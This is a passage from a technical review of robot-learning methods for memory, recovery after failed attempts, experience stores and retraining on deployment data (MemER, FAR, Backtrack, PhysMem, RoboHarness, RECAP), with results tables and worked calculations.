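In the successful cube-placing episode, the model also recorded actions as done before the robot had performed them. At the first step, it issued the instruction to pick up the cube and noted that it had already picked it up once. It later counted placements too early in the same way. This did no harm because every action worked, but a missed grasp would have made the note false. The training data contained very few failures, and Musson and Laurent acknowledge that their models did not learn to recover from errors consistently.

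### Keeping selected images

A robot can also keep a few of its old camera images. *MemER* (Sridhar, Pan and colleagues, 2025) stores up to eight keyframes, which are images the system has selected as worth keeping. Its high-level part, a fine-tuned vision-language model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B), runs about once a second. It receives the instruction, the stored keyframes and the last eight frames, which cover about four seconds. It then outputs the next subtask and nominates any recent frames to keep. A π0.5 model carries out the subtask.

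Because the model often nominates nearly identical frames, MemER groups nominations that are no more than five frames apart and keeps the middle one from each group. If the model nominates frames 1, 3, 3, 4 and 10, the first four form one group and frame 10 forms another, so MemER keeps frames 3 and 10. Repeated nominations count separately, which makes MemER more likely to keep frames that the model has nominated more than once.

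To train this selection, a person set a simple rule for each type of subtask. The rule for looking into a bin was to keep the last frame, which shows the contents, and the rule for putting a scoop back in position was to keep no frames. The team collected 50 demonstrations for each of three tasks, plus 10 to 15 corrections per task for the part that moves the arm.

In the first task, the robot had to find three toys, one request at a time, in three bins that it could see into only by looking from above. The second was to put exact numbers of scoops of two foods into bowls. In the third, the robot had to clear two shelves, dust both and return the objects to their original places. Each method had 20 trials per task, and every method used the same π0.5 model to move the arm:

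| What the high-level part received | Toys found (of 60) | Toys found without needless searching (of 60) | Scoops too many or too few | Shelf steps completed (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 32 | 25 | 61 | 21 |
| Last 8 frames | 38 | 31 | 26 | 51 |
| Last 32 frames | 47 | 41 | 12 | 46 |
| Last 8 frames and past subtasks as text | 40 | 28 | 10 | 49 |
| Last 8 frames and keyframes (MemER) | 59 | 57 | 1 | 77 |
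| MemER with past subtasks as text | 59 | 49 | 13 | 75 |
| A person chose the subtasks | 58 | 58 | 0 | 73 |

MemER did about as well as a person choosing the subtasks, so most of its remaining errors probably came from the arm's movements. Showing the model 32 recent frames was much less effective and took about a second of computing each time.

Adding text to the keyframes made MemER worse at counting, with 13 wrong scoops instead of one. Sridhar and colleagues found that the model relied too much on the last subtask in its memory. When the robot paused or retried a grasp, the model tended to follow the usual order of the demonstrations instead of what the cameras showed. They concluded that images alone were the most reliable memory for these tasks.

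This result is limited evidence against MEM's notes because the text in MemER's tests consisted of past subtask instructions, much like the plain list that also did badly in MEM's tests. Neither team compared keyframes with a written summary that the model updates itself. The toy search does show an advantage of images, though. A robot looking for one toy may see another that it will need later. A picture of the bin shows both, but the subtask text mentions only the toy the robot was asked to find.

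Repeated attempts remain a problem when the memory keeps images. MemER's high-level part also became less able to cope with pauses and retries after fine-tuning on expert demonstrations. Sridhar and colleagues reduced this effect by blending 80% of the fine-tuned weights with 20% of the original ones, which improved performance or left it unchanged on every task.

Torne and colleagues argue that keyframes are too far apart in time to show how the robot and its surroundings move, and that text alone loses the exact angle and height of a grasp, which a robot needs to correct a slip. They therefore combine notes with recent video. MemER also supplies recent frames alongside its older images, but it cannot discard keyframes that are no longer useful. Sridhar and colleagues expect this to become a problem in tasks that require hours of memory.

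## Changing strategy after a failed attempt

The part of MEM's policy that moves the arm can try something different after a failed grasp, as long as the failure is still in the recent video it sees. Smooth demonstrations seldom show how to change approach after a failure, so Torne and colleagues fine-tuned the model on human corrections.

### Training on corrections

For the chopstick task, the team let the policy run until it missed, then a person took over and demonstrated a better movement, such as a lower grasp. For a refrigerator task, they recorded demonstrators who did not know at first which way the door opened, so the recordings contain a failed attempt followed by a successful one. In both cases, the failed attempt stayed in the model's short-term memory while the model learned to produce the correction.

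A closed refrigerator looks much the same before and after a failed pull, so a policy without memory learns from similar images after which people sometimes pulled on the left and sometimes on the right. If 60% of the recorded pulls are on the left, the policy will tend to pull left about 60% of the time, whatever it has just tried. A policy with memory also receives the failed pull as input. It can learn to switch sides because people in the recordings follow a failed pull on the left with a pull on the right.

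Corrections probably also reduce causal confusion, because copying the last movement gives the wrong answer after a failure.

During data collection, a person noticed each failure. During deployment, MEM has no separate person, sensor or model to judge whether an attempt worked, so the policy has to recognize failures from its own video.

### The chopstick and the refrigerator

In the chopstick test, the robot had to pick up a flat chopstick from a table of adjustable height and put it in a bin. The team collected corrections with the table in the upper half of its range, then tested the policies at the lowest setting, so the robot had to reach lower than in any of the corrections. In the refrigerator test, it wasn't obvious which side the door's hinge was on, and an episode counted as a success only if the robot opened the door within four grasps.

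Torne and colleagues fine-tuned MEM and a π0.6 model without memory on the same corrections, and found that the model with memory was much better at using them. The extra data alone therefore can't explain the difference. The paper presents the results as a chart, and one reader who summarized it, davidlxu, in *[Paper Notes] MEM*, puts the gains at about 11% for the chopstick and 62% for the refrigerator.

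These figures are best treated as approximate. Each policy had ten trials per task, so success rates could differ only by multiples of ten percentage points. If the gains are in percentage points, they amount to about one extra success in ten for the chopstick and six for the refrigerator. At success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 22 points, so chance could easily explain the chopstick result but is unlikely to explain the refrigerator result.

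It makes sense that memory would help more with the refrigerator. An image of a table gives some indication of its height, so a policy without memory can learn from the corrections to reach lower. The closed door gives almost no indication of which way it opens, so the robot has to pull it to find out.

In his conference talk, Torne says that policies without memory heavily overfit to their environment, while those with memory learn "the right hypothesis and recovery behaviors". For example, a policy without memory can learn which side of a refrigerator usually worked in the training data, but one with memory can learn to try the other side after a failed attempt, which also works on refrigerators where the usual side is wrong.

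The model without memory also lacked MEM's pre-training on video sequences. A more direct test would run the fine-tuned MEM model twice, once with the failed attempt in its video and once with those frames masked.

### What switching is worth

Torne and colleagues chose the four-grasp limit to distinguish deliberate switching from repeated random tries. Some arithmetic shows how well it does this.

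Suppose a robot without memory picks the wrong side of the door 80% of the time, and each choice is independent of the last. The chance of four wrong choices in a row is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the robot opens the door within four tries about 59% of the time. If it instead always repeats its first choice, it succeeds only 20% of the time. A robot that switches sides after a failure needs at most two tries, and 1.8 on average.

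| How the robot chooses a side | Success within two tries | Success within four tries |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats its first choice, which is wrong 80% of the time | 20% | 20% |
| Chooses again each time, wrong 80% of the time | 36% | 59% |
| Chooses again each time, wrong 50% of the time | 75% | 94% |
| Switches sides after a failure | 100% | 100% |

The four-grasp limit would therefore barely distinguish a robot that switches sides after a failed grasp from one that guesses evenly between the two sides. A two-grasp limit would have been a stricter test.

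If the gap in the real test was 62 points, the policy without memory opened the door in at most 38% of episodes. If it chose a side independently on each attempt, it would have to pick the wrong one at least 89% of the time to do so badly. This fits Physical Intelligence's description of the model without memory as repeating the same approach.

So far, we have assumed that the door opens whenever the robot pulls on the correct side, but a gripper can slip. Suppose a pull on the correct side works only 70% of the time. A robot that chooses again on each try, with an 80% chance of picking the wrong side, now has a 45% chance of opening the door within four tries. One that switches sides after every failure has a 91% chance, although a slip sometimes makes it leave the correct side. If the robot can tell a slip from a door that won't move, and switches only in the second case, its chance rises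 to about 98%. A record that the last attempt failed doesn't show whether the gripper slipped, but recent video might.

### Limits of the two tests

People had already shown the model how to correct both kinds of failure. The chopstick test goes somewhat further because it used a table height outside the range of the corrections, but the remedy was still to reach lower. Neither test shows that the model can invent a new strategy. If a refrigerator had a child lock, for example, a model trained only to try the other side might keep alternating between the two sides.

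The method also depends on what the corrections contain. If people usually pull harder after a failure, the model can learn to do that too. Covering many kinds of failure could require many more recordings, and two tasks are too few to show how far corrections for some failures carry over to others.

The change in behaviour is also temporary. Once the failed pull is no longer in the video, the policy can return to its first choice unless another system has recorded that the pull failed.

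### Updating the policy between attempts

Two methods from 2026 add recovery to an existing policy without asking people to demonstrate it. In July, Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, described Failure-Aware Retry, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It changes the policy's weights after each failed attempt, so it is a very fast form of deployment retraining and not in-context adaptation. It works as follows:

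1. The robot makes an attempt. The system learns that the attempt failed from outside feedback or because time ran out.
2. A separate network, called a critic, estimates how promising each moment of the attempt was. The system blames the action chunks during which this estimate fell the most.
3. For each blamed chunk, the system draws alternatives from the current policy. It discards those that are too similar to the blamed chunk or too different from it, and keeps the ones the critic rates highest.
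4. The system makes ten small adjustments to the weights, so that the policy becomes more likely to produce the alternatives and less likely to produce the blamed chunks. This takes a few seconds.
5. The arm returns to its starting position, while the objects stay where the failed attempt left them. The robot tries again with small random changes added to its movements.

The adjustments in step 4 reduce the following quantity:

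L = −log σ(β[ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)])

Here A⁻ is a blamed chunk and A⁺ is an alternative. The term ℓ is the policy's error in removing noise from a chunk, and a lower error means the policy is more likely to produce that chunk. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. L decreases when the error for the alternative falls relative to the error for the blamed chunk.

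In one example, the gripper pushed a can away while trying to grasp it. FAR traced the failure to the moment of contact, and the robot grasped the can on its second attempt.

Hao and colleagues compared FAR with a single try, with plain retries using an unchanged policy, and with Bellman-Guided Retrials. The last of these is an earlier method that leaves the weights unchanged but avoids movements resembling recent failures. Except in the single-try condition, the simulated robot had up to five tries:

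| Simulated tasks | Single try | Plain retries | Bellman-Guided Retrials | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks from ManiSkill and RoboSuite | 47.0% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 63.4% |
| Three tasks from RoboMimic | 52.2% | 64.9% | 65.1% | 70.9% |

Most of the improvement came from letting the robot try again. Plain retries added about 12 points in the first group and 13 in the second, and FAR added another 4 and 6. These smaller gains are also less certain because results varied considerably across the three training and test runs, which used different random seeds. Hao and colleagues suggest that Bellman-Guided Retrials did poorly because a failed attempt often moves the object, which makes avoiding the old movement less useful.

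When FAR's parts were tested separately on a selection of the tasks, plain retries averaged 68.3%. Adding only the random changes in movement raised the average to 72.0%, adding only the weight updates raised it to 72.8%, and adding both raised it to 74.9%. Random variation was therefore nearly as useful here as learning from the failure.

Training the policy only to avoid its failed movements, without better alternatives to learn from, lowered the average success rate to 61.3%, worse than plain retries. In the door-opening task, the success rate was 44.0%, compared with 80.7% for plain retries. Hao and colleagues explain that learning only what to avoid can quickly distort the rest of the policy's behaviour.

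A real robot arm attempted three tasks, with 20 episodes per task and up to three tries per episode. FAR's average success rate was 11.7 percentage points higher than the standard policy's, or about seven more successes in 60 episodes. FAR helped little with the drawer task, which the standard policy already did well, and more with the harder tasks.

These experiments used small policies, each trained from scratch on a single task, sometimes from only a few demonstrations. Hao and colleagues have not yet tested FAR on a VLA, where changing the weights for one task could also affect others. They also acknowledge that FAR needs better failure detection and safer exploration during retries.

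FAR also makes a robot harder to check before delivery, because the robot makes its second attempt with weights that did not exist when the manufacturer tested it. The weights may change again before a third attempt.

### Retracing the arm's path

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, October 2026) presents a recovery method that leaves the VLA frozen. The system, Backtrack, adds a small network that uses the VLA's internal signals to estimate the probability that the current episode will fail. This network has less than 1% as many parameters as the VLA. Landeg and Tambe trained it on thousands of the VLA's own episodes, labelled only by whether they succeeded.

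When the estimate exceeds a threshold, a controller pauses the policy, moves the arm back along its recent path, and then returns control to the unchanged policy. The controller retraces the arm's recorded movements rather than the commands it received, because an obstacle may have blocked some of the commanded movements. It also reverses the gripper's actions, so the gripper opens again if the arm retreats past the point where it grasped an object.

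For π0.5, the method intervenes only when the estimated probability of failure exceeds 99%. The robot then retreats for 50 time steps, at most three times in an episode.

Landeg and Tambe tested three VLAs with and without Backtrack on LIBERO-Long, the longer tasks in the LIBERO simulation. Backtrack raised the success rate of SmolVLA, a compact model, from 61.0% to 68.4% (19% fewer failures), that of π0-FAST from 85.3% to 92.4% (48% fewer), and that of π0.5 from 94.7% to 96.3% (30% fewer). The policies without Backtrack had the same amount of time, so extra time does not explain the difference.

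The result for π0.5 is less certain than the others. The researchers chose each policy's settings using three of the five random seeds in the final test. On the remaining two seeds, π0.5 gained only 0.7 points instead of 1.6, while the other two models still gained more than seven points.

False alarms limit how much a method like this can help. Suppose a policy succeeds in a fraction S of episodes and fails in a fraction F. If the method rescues a fraction c of the failures and spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by cF − bS. On one set of short LIBERO tasks, π0.5 already succeeded 99.2% of the time, so spoiling 1% of the successes would outweigh rescuing every failure. On the three groups of shorter tasks, Backtrack's effects ranged from a gain of 5.1 points to a loss of 0.4.

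A lower threshold catches more failures but interrupts more attempts that would have succeeded. Landeg and Tambe tested the failure predictor on 2,772 recorded π0.5 episodes, 135 of which had failed. At a threshold of 99%, it flagged 80% of the failures and 2.0% of the successes, or roughly 108 correct alarms and 53 false ones. At 90%, it flagged 96% of the failures and 6.1% of the successes, or about 130 correct alarms and 161 false ones. In a live simulation at the 90% threshold, a version with longer retreats lowered the success rate by 1.9 percentage points.

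Backtrack detects that an attempt is going badly but gives the policy no record of what went wrong. The next attempt may differ because the arm returns only approximately to its earlier position, because an object has moved, or because the policy starts from new random noise. Landeg and Tambe acknowledge that the method does not generate a new strategy. In the refrigerator example, it could move the arm away from the wrong side of the door, but a policy that chooses that side 80% of the time would probably choose it again.

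Retracing a path does not put displaced objects back, and the arm may push them further as it returns. Landeg and Tambe tested Backtrack only in simulation, so its effects on a real robot among breakable objects are unknown.

### Walking robots and company claims

Walking robots also need to adapt to things their cameras can't show, such as a slippery floor or a weakened motor. These conditions change how the joints respond to commands, so the robot gets feedback with every step. A policy that receives a history of its commands and joint positions could use this feedback to adjust its movements without changing its weights.

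LocoFormer, a 2025 system by Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, takes this approach under the name "long-context adaptation". Hao and colleagues say it adapts walking models to different robot bodies and physical conditions during use. Pathak co-founded the robotics company Skild AI, so reports of the system's abilities should be treated as company claims until outside researchers reproduce them. Success at walking would also be weak evidence that the approach works for opening refrigerators, where the robot may get no useful feedback until it pulls the door.

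Generalist AI claims in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* that its robot model can attempt a new object-handling task after receiving a single demonstration in its 30-second input window, with no additional training. The demonstration can come from a person using handheld grippers or from a robot. The company reports an average success rate of 59% on tasks such as opening jars and handling zippers, which it calls modest.

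If the claim is correct, a model can learn more from its input than which of two familiar strategies to use. But the demonstration shows the robot what to do, whereas a failed attempt shows only one thing that didn't work. The robot still has to find an alternative, from its training or by exploring.

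## Lessons kept from one task to the next without retraining

A robot with MEM loses what it has learned about a refrigerator door when the episode ends. The four systems below keep such lessons in an experience store, without changing the model's weights. Some save written rules about how objects behave, while others save the arm's movements.

### Recording, retrieving and revising

A typical experience store works in a cycle:

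1. The software records what the robot sensed and did during an attempt.
2. A success detector (a person, sensor or model) judges whether the attempt worked.
3. The software stores the record, or a lesson drawn from it, with a description of the situation.
4. In a later episode, it retrieves the records whose descriptions best match the present situation.
5. It uses them to influence the robot, for example by adding text to a model's input or by adjusting a movement.
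6. It revises the store in light of the new result.

For step 4, the software usually represents each situation as a vector, which a neural network computes from the camera images and sometimes the instruction. A common way to compare two vectors a and b is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

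Suppose a robot faces a closed drawer, which its software describes as (3, 4, 0). The store holds a note about a sticking drawer, described as (4, 3, 0), and a note about a refrigerator, described as (0, 3, 4). All three vectors have length 5. The similarity to the first note is (12 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.96, and to the second it is (0 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.48. With a cutoff of 0.8, the software retrieves only the note about the sticking drawer. Real descriptions contain many more numbers, and a single number usually has no simple meaning.

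A high score means that the network represents two situations as similar, but the same action may not work in both. For example, a drawer that sticks can look exactly like one that slides freely.

### How PhysMem turns attempts into rules

*PhysMem* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by testing lessons against new attempts. The system keeps written rules about physical behaviour, such as how hard to push a ball at a given distance from an obstacle. A frozen vision-language model, Gemini-3.0-Flash, decides where to place a part or how to push a ball, and a conventional controller moves the arm. Because the controller never changes, any improvement has to come from better decisions, and PhysMem does not improve the movements of a VLA.

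The system learns as follows:

1. After each action, it records the images, the action, the result and a short structured description, such as the type of action and the shape of the object.
2. It calculates what fraction of the rules in use agreed with the result. If any rule was wrong, the system treats the experience as a surprise and gives it priority for learning. If all were right, it strengthens them.
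3. It groups similar experiences, and a second model drafts hypotheses from each group. A hypothesis can advise the robot to avoid an action, prefer an action, or do one thing before another.
4. It checks each hypothesis against attempts at the relevant type of action. If at least 70% of them succeed, the hypothesis gains up to 0.1 in confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 30% or fewer succeed, it loses up to 0.1. In between, the change is only 0.02.
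5. It promotes a hypothesis to a principle once confidence exceeds 0.8, at least three episodes support it, and at least 85% of the relevant episodes agree with it. It deletes a hypothesis if confidence falls to 0.3 or lower and at least two episodes contradict it.
6. After a promotion, the principle takes the place of the records that supported it, and the system can delete them to save space.

The system also multiplies each principle's score by 0.995 per episode, so a principle that gets no further support loses half its score after about 138 episodes.

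One hypothesis the system later rejected shows why testing matters. The robot had to pack irregular plastic parts on a grid, and early on it had placed three q-shaped parts successfully without rotating them. The system proposed placing all such parts that way, with a confidence of 0.62. Later, an unrotated part hit its neighbour, and another part fitted more tightly after a half turn. Confidence fell to 0.18, and the system deleted the hypothesis five episodes after proposing it. The early placements had worked because the neighbouring cells happened to be empty.

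Li and colleagues' system does not strictly verify lessons before applying them, although they describe it that way. The planner's prompt contains hypotheses still under test as well as principles, each with a confidence score. Some of this is hard to avoid, since the system can only test a hypothesis if the robot does something relevant to it. Still, a wrong hypothesis can influence the robot for several episodes before the system rejects it.

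### PhysMem on a real robot

Li and colleagues tested the system on a real robot arm in sessions of more than 30 minutes, with three runs per condition. In the parts-packing task, the score rose from −1 to 9.7 with memory and stayed near zero without it. In a second task, the robot had at most six pushes to move a toy football through an archway and past obstacles to a target. It scored 14.7 with memory, 11.0 when it could use only half of its experiences, and 0.7 without memory. In a third task, stacking five irregular stones, the system did almost as well with half of its experiences as with all of them.

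These scores are points, not percentages. In the ball task, the robot earns one point for each push that moves the ball, three for getting it through the archway, and five for reaching the target, plus a bonus for finishing early. It loses points for collisions. A robot that reaches the target on its sixth push without a penalty scores 14 points, and one that never reaches it scores at most nine. An average of 14.7 therefore means the robot usually reached the target.

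The team then changed the objects, for example by replacing the football with a tennis ball. They tested whether principles from earlier sessions still helped, with and without further learning during the test. The table gives successes in ten trials:

| Earlier principles | Further learning | Packing parts | Pushing a new ball | Stacking stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 2 | 7 |
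| Yes | No | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 | 9 |

The paper's headline improvement from 10% to 40% comes from the new balls, where the robot went from one success in ten trials to four in ten. If the two conditions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. The three tasks together give stronger evidence, with the robot succeeding in 17 of 30 trials when it had both earlier principles and further learning, compared with 5 of 30 when it had neither.

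It makes sense that the stone rules carried over better than the ball rules. A rule such as using the largest high-friction stone as the base still applies to a new set of stones, but a rule about how hard to push a football may be wrong for a ball that rolls or bounces differently. Further learning gives the robot a chance to replace the ball rule.

### The comparison with direct retrieval

PhysMem's best-known figure, a success rate of 76%, comes from a simulation in which a robot inserts bricks into a board. Some bricks block others, so the planner has to find a workable order. Li and colleagues used the same frozen planner with several kinds of memory and ran 100 episodes for each result:

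| Memory | Easy (2–3 bricks) | Medium (4–5) | Hard (6–8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 53% | 28% |
| Direct retrieval of similar experiences | 48% | 23% | 8% |
| Retrieval in the style of MemER | 85% | 53% | 19% |
| Full history, in the style of MemoryVLA | 69% | 35% | 13% |
| Written reflections on past attempts | 86% | 61% | 31% |
| PhysMem without verification | 85% | 64% | 27% |
| PhysMem | 89% | 76% | 39% |

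Li and colleagues' project website shows the 76% success rate beside the claim "3.3× vs. Baseline" without naming the task. The ratio matches the comparison on the medium level between PhysMem, at 76%, and direct retrieval, at 23%. Direct retrieval did much worse than the planner without memory, and PhysMem's success rate was only about 1.4 times that planner's.

On the medium level, PhysMem without verification scored 11 points higher than the system with no memory, and verification added another 12. On the hard level, PhysMem without verification did no better than the planner alone. Written rules therefore seem to help with simpler problems even if some are wrong, while harder problems seem to require better rules.

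The MemER and MemoryVLA entries are simplified versions that need no training, so the table is weak evidence of how the full systems would perform. The simulator also gave PhysMem's records information that a real robot would have to work out, including which bricks were blocking a slot. This probably made useful rules easier to find.

PhysMem's benefit also depends heavily on the planner. On the medium level, it added 23 points to Gemini-3-Flash, 14 to GPT-5.1, 12 to Qwen3-VL and 5 to Gemini-ER-1.5. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the system brings out physical knowledge the model already has and, if so, the store can't make up for a weak model.

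### RoboHarness: diagnosing failures

Many robots run a VLA that produces movements directly, without a separate planner that could read a list of rules. *RoboHarness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a different team based at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses stored experience to change the VLA's input.

RoboHarness keeps successes and failures in separate banks. Each record contains a vector for the situation, the instruction, selected video frames, a list of objects, and details such as when to retry. Failure records also include a written diagnosis, for example that the policy confused the target with a similar object.

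Before a new task, the system retrieves similar successes and failures. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, compares them with the current scene and can choose one or more of five interventions:

- It can recolour or highlight the target in the camera image.
- It can erase distracting objects from the image.
- It can rewrite a rambling instruction as a short command.
- It can split a long task into shorter ones, with a reset between them.
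- It can move the arm back to an earlier point and try again.

After the task, the model diagnoses what happened and adds a record. It then compares the new record with similar old ones and can rewrite their diagnoses. This lets it correct a mistaken diagnosis, but the system may already have acted on the mistake.

The team reports that in simulation, a frozen π0.5 policy's success rate rose from 2.3% to 57.2% on a benchmark that moves objects away from their usual positions, and from 1.7% to 76.9% in a test with five identical bowls. These figures combine the effects of the memory and the interventions. If a policy fails because it can't tell which bowl to pick up, highlighting the right one can greatly improve its success rate, even if an engineer chose that intervention without using the memory.

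One experiment separated the two effects by giving the vision-language model the same interventions but different amounts of memory in a cluttered scene. The success rate was 19.2% without memory, 48.8% with records that had received only an initial diagnosis, and 60.1% with records that the system had later revised.

The evidence for storing failures is weaker. The system needed an average of 7.40 rounds of reasoning and intervention to find a good plan without memory, 1.47 with only successes in memory, and 1.07 with both successes and failures. The team does not report how much the failure bank changes the final success rate. They also used Qwen3-VL-32B to grade the quality of the system's reasoning, which the same model had produced.

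Erasing objects from the policy's input is also risky outside simulation, because the objects are still on the table and the arm can hit them.

### Retrieve-then-Steer: starting from a past success

A policy that identifies the right object but grasps it poorly needs more than better inputs. *Retrieve-then-Steer* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores movements that worked and uses them to guide the policy towards similar ones.

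A separate model watches each attempt and estimates the robot's progress toward the goal, using one successful demonstration as a reference. If the estimated progress never gets high enough, the system discards the attempt. Otherwise, it keeps only the movements up to the point of greatest progress, which can remove later mistakes such as knocking over an object after placing it correctly.

When the robot faces a similar situation, the system finds stored movements by cosine similarity. It removes any that differ too much from the others, then averages the rest, giving more weight to the closest matches. The result, A*, is an estimate of a good movement.

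The system does not simply execute A*. A flow-matching policy normally starts from random noise ε, but Retrieve-then-Steer starts it partway towards A*:

starting point = τA* + (1 − τ)ε

τ ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how strongly memory guides the policy. With τ = 0, the policy starts from pure noise as usual. With τ = 0.4, it starts from a mix of 40% remembered movement and 60% noise, then completes the process using the current images. The system raises τ when the retrieved situations closely match the current one and their movements agree with each other. If it finds no suitable memory, the policy runs normally.

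The gains were modest but appeared with several policies. On LIBERO-Long, also known as LIBERO-10, success rose with memory from 92.4% to 94.4% for π0.5 and from 81.6% to 84.4% for π0. But on one task, placing a book in a holder, π0.5's success fell from 100% to 92%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested π0.5 on real two-armed robots. Success rose from 72% to 80% at stacking bowls, from 40% to 52% at passing a cube between hands, and from 42% to 50% at folding T-shirts. The robots placed all four test tubes in a rack in 24% of trials, up from 18%.

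This kind of memory can easily hurt performance, and two variations did worse than having no memory. Executing the retrieved movement directly lowered π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Long to 87.8%, and storing every attempt, whether or not it worked, lowered it to 87.6%.

### Retrieve in Time, Correct in Frequency

A robot that searches its memory by matching single images can retrieve a movement from the wrong stage of a task. A gripper beside a mug may look much the same just before picking it up as just after putting it down. *Retrieve in Time, Correct in Frequency* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares everything the robot has seen in the current episode with complete recordings of past successes.

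For each recording, the system keeps a running cost J for every point q that the robot might have reached. A lower cost means a better match. Each time the policy is about to produce a chunk, the system updates the cost:

Jₜ(q) = cₜ(q) + min over δ of [Jₜ₋₁(q − δ) + γ|δ − 1|]

The term cₜ(q) is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the current image and the image at point q. δ is how far the robot has advanced through the recording since the last update. It can be zero if the robot is stuck, or more than one if it is working faster than in the recording. The constant γ sets the penalty for any pace other than one step per update. Since δ is never negative, the match can't move backwards. The system picks the recording and point with the lowest average cost and retrieves the movement that came next.

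The system then makes a small correction to the policy's chunk. It uses the discrete cosine transform to express each movement as a sum of slow waves, which describe the overall sweep of the arm, and fast waves, which describe fine adjustments. For some of the slow waves, it subtracts the wave's strength in the policy's movement from its strength in the remembered one, limits the size of the difference, and adds one-tenth of the result to the policy's wave. If a wave has a strength of 2.0 in the policy's movement and 3.0 in the remembered one, and the difference is within the limit, the new strength is 2.1. The system leaves the fast waves and the commands that open and close the gripper unchanged.

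Fan and colleagues tested this in simulation with a frozen π0-FAST policy. Across four groups of LIBERO tasks, successes rose from 1,727 to 1,768 in 2,000 episodes (86.4% to 88.4%). Most of the improvement came from LIBERO-Long, where the success rate rose from 61.6% to 68.6%. Six of its ten tasks improved, one stayed the same and three got worse.

Both parts of the method mattered on LIBERO-Long. Matching only the current image reduced the success rate to 63.6%. Applying the correction to the whole movement instead of just its slow part reduced it to 50.0%, well below the policy without memory. The full method adds only about 12 milliseconds of computing time per chunk, and developers can use it without access to the policy's internal calculations.

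The researchers collected the successful recordings beforehand and did not add to them during the test, so the results show only what a ready-made store can do. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a robot improves as it gathers its own experience, in a run of 300 simulated attempts at putting pots on a stove. The robot started with an empty store, and its overall success rate gradually rose above that of the policy without memory and then levelled off.

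### What the designs trade away

| System | Does it store failures? | Does it test a lesson before using it? | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysMem | Yes | Principles, yes; the planner also receives hypotheses still under test | Yes, as written rules |
| RoboHarness | Yes, with a diagnosis | No, but it can revise the diagnosis later | Mostly, as text and images |
| Retrieve-then-Steer | No | It checks only that the original attempt worked | No, the store holds image vectors and movements |
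| Retrieve in Time, Correct in Frequency | No | It checks only that the original attempt worked | No, the store holds compressed image vectors and movements |

A store that keeps only successes can't help until the robot has succeeded at least once. A robot that succeeds in 18% of attempts, as π0.5 did with the four test tubes, needs between five and six attempts on average to get its first success. If the robot always fails at a task, the store stays empty. PhysMem can learn from those failures, and on the hard brick tasks 68% of its principles were about what to avoid.

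Whether a failure is useful depends on how the system stores it. If it is stored as a written rule, a planner can use the rule to avoid repeating the mistake. Retrieve-then-Steer stores movements for its policy to imitate, so there is no obvious way to use a failed one, which is why mixing in failures made its performance worse.

Testing matters because even a real success can be a poor guide to a new situation. In three of these projects, a simple way of reusing experience did worse than using none: PhysMem's direct retrieval, Retrieve-then-Steer's direct replay, and Fan and colleagues' correction of the whole movement. PhysMem addresses this by testing its rules. The other two systems, which store movements, let the policy depart from what they retrieve. This limits the damage from a bad match, but the system doesn't learn that the match was bad, so it may retrieve the same movement again.

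Readable lessons make mistakes easier for a person to find, but they can be just as wrong as unreadable ones. The rule about unrotated parts was wrong even though it was clear and plausible, and RoboHarness's diagnoses are a model's guesses about causes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that PhysMem's written principles describe continuous motion and changing forces poorly, while the stores of movements can capture these more directly.

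## Retraining on what robots experience in use

An experience store leaves the policy's weights frozen, so a stored lesson helps only when the software retrieves it. Deployment retraining puts the lesson into the weights. It works as a loop:

1. Robots attempt tasks with the current policy, and their software records what they sensed and did.
2. A success detector, usually a person, labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
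3. A training program uses the labelled recordings to adjust the weights.
4. The robots receive the new weights and produce the next set of recordings.

The third step is the difficult one because imitation learning makes recorded movements more likely, so applying it to everything a robot did would also reinforce the robot's mistakes. The outcome label doesn't show which movements were mistakes, a problem researchers call credit assignment. In an example from Physical Intelligence's summary of *π*0.6*, a robot grips an espresso machine's portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) at a bad angle, then fails to insert it. The failure appears during the insertion, but the movement to change is the earlier grasp.

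### RECAP: labelling each movement as better or worse

Physical Intelligence's method, RECAP, handles credit assignment with a second network called a value function. At each moment of an attempt, this network estimates how many time steps remain until the task succeeds. The developers train it on past attempts and treat a failed attempt as having a very large number of steps left.

RECAP then compares the estimates from two moments 50 steps apart:

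advantage = (steps left at first) − (steps left later) − 50

Suppose the value function estimates that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later it estimates 330. The advantage is 400 − 330 − 50 = 20, so the robot made more progress than expected. If a bad grasp raises the second estimate to 500, the advantage is −150. The value function can therefore be used to identify the grasp as a mistake, even though the insertion fails much later.

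One round of RECAP works as follows:

1. Robots attempt the task. A person labels the outcomes, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
2. The developers train the value function on all the data collected for the task so far.
3. They label each recorded movement "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". They usually set the cutoff so that about 40% of the movements in the robot's own attempts count as positive.
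4. They train the policy on all the recordings, good and bad, with the label as part of its text input.
5. In use, the robot's software always supplies the positive label.

The policy also learns to produce bad movements, but it associates them with the negative label. π0.7's labels for speed, quality and mistakes work on the same principle, so slow and failed attempts stay in the training data, and the model can still learn from them how objects move. RECAP's labels can also change within an episode, so the good movements in a failed attempt can be used as positive examples.

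Some probability theory shows what the positive label does. With A for the action chunk, o for the observation and g for the instruction, Bayes' rule gives:

π(A | positive, o, g) ∝ π(A | o, g) × p(positive | A, o, g)

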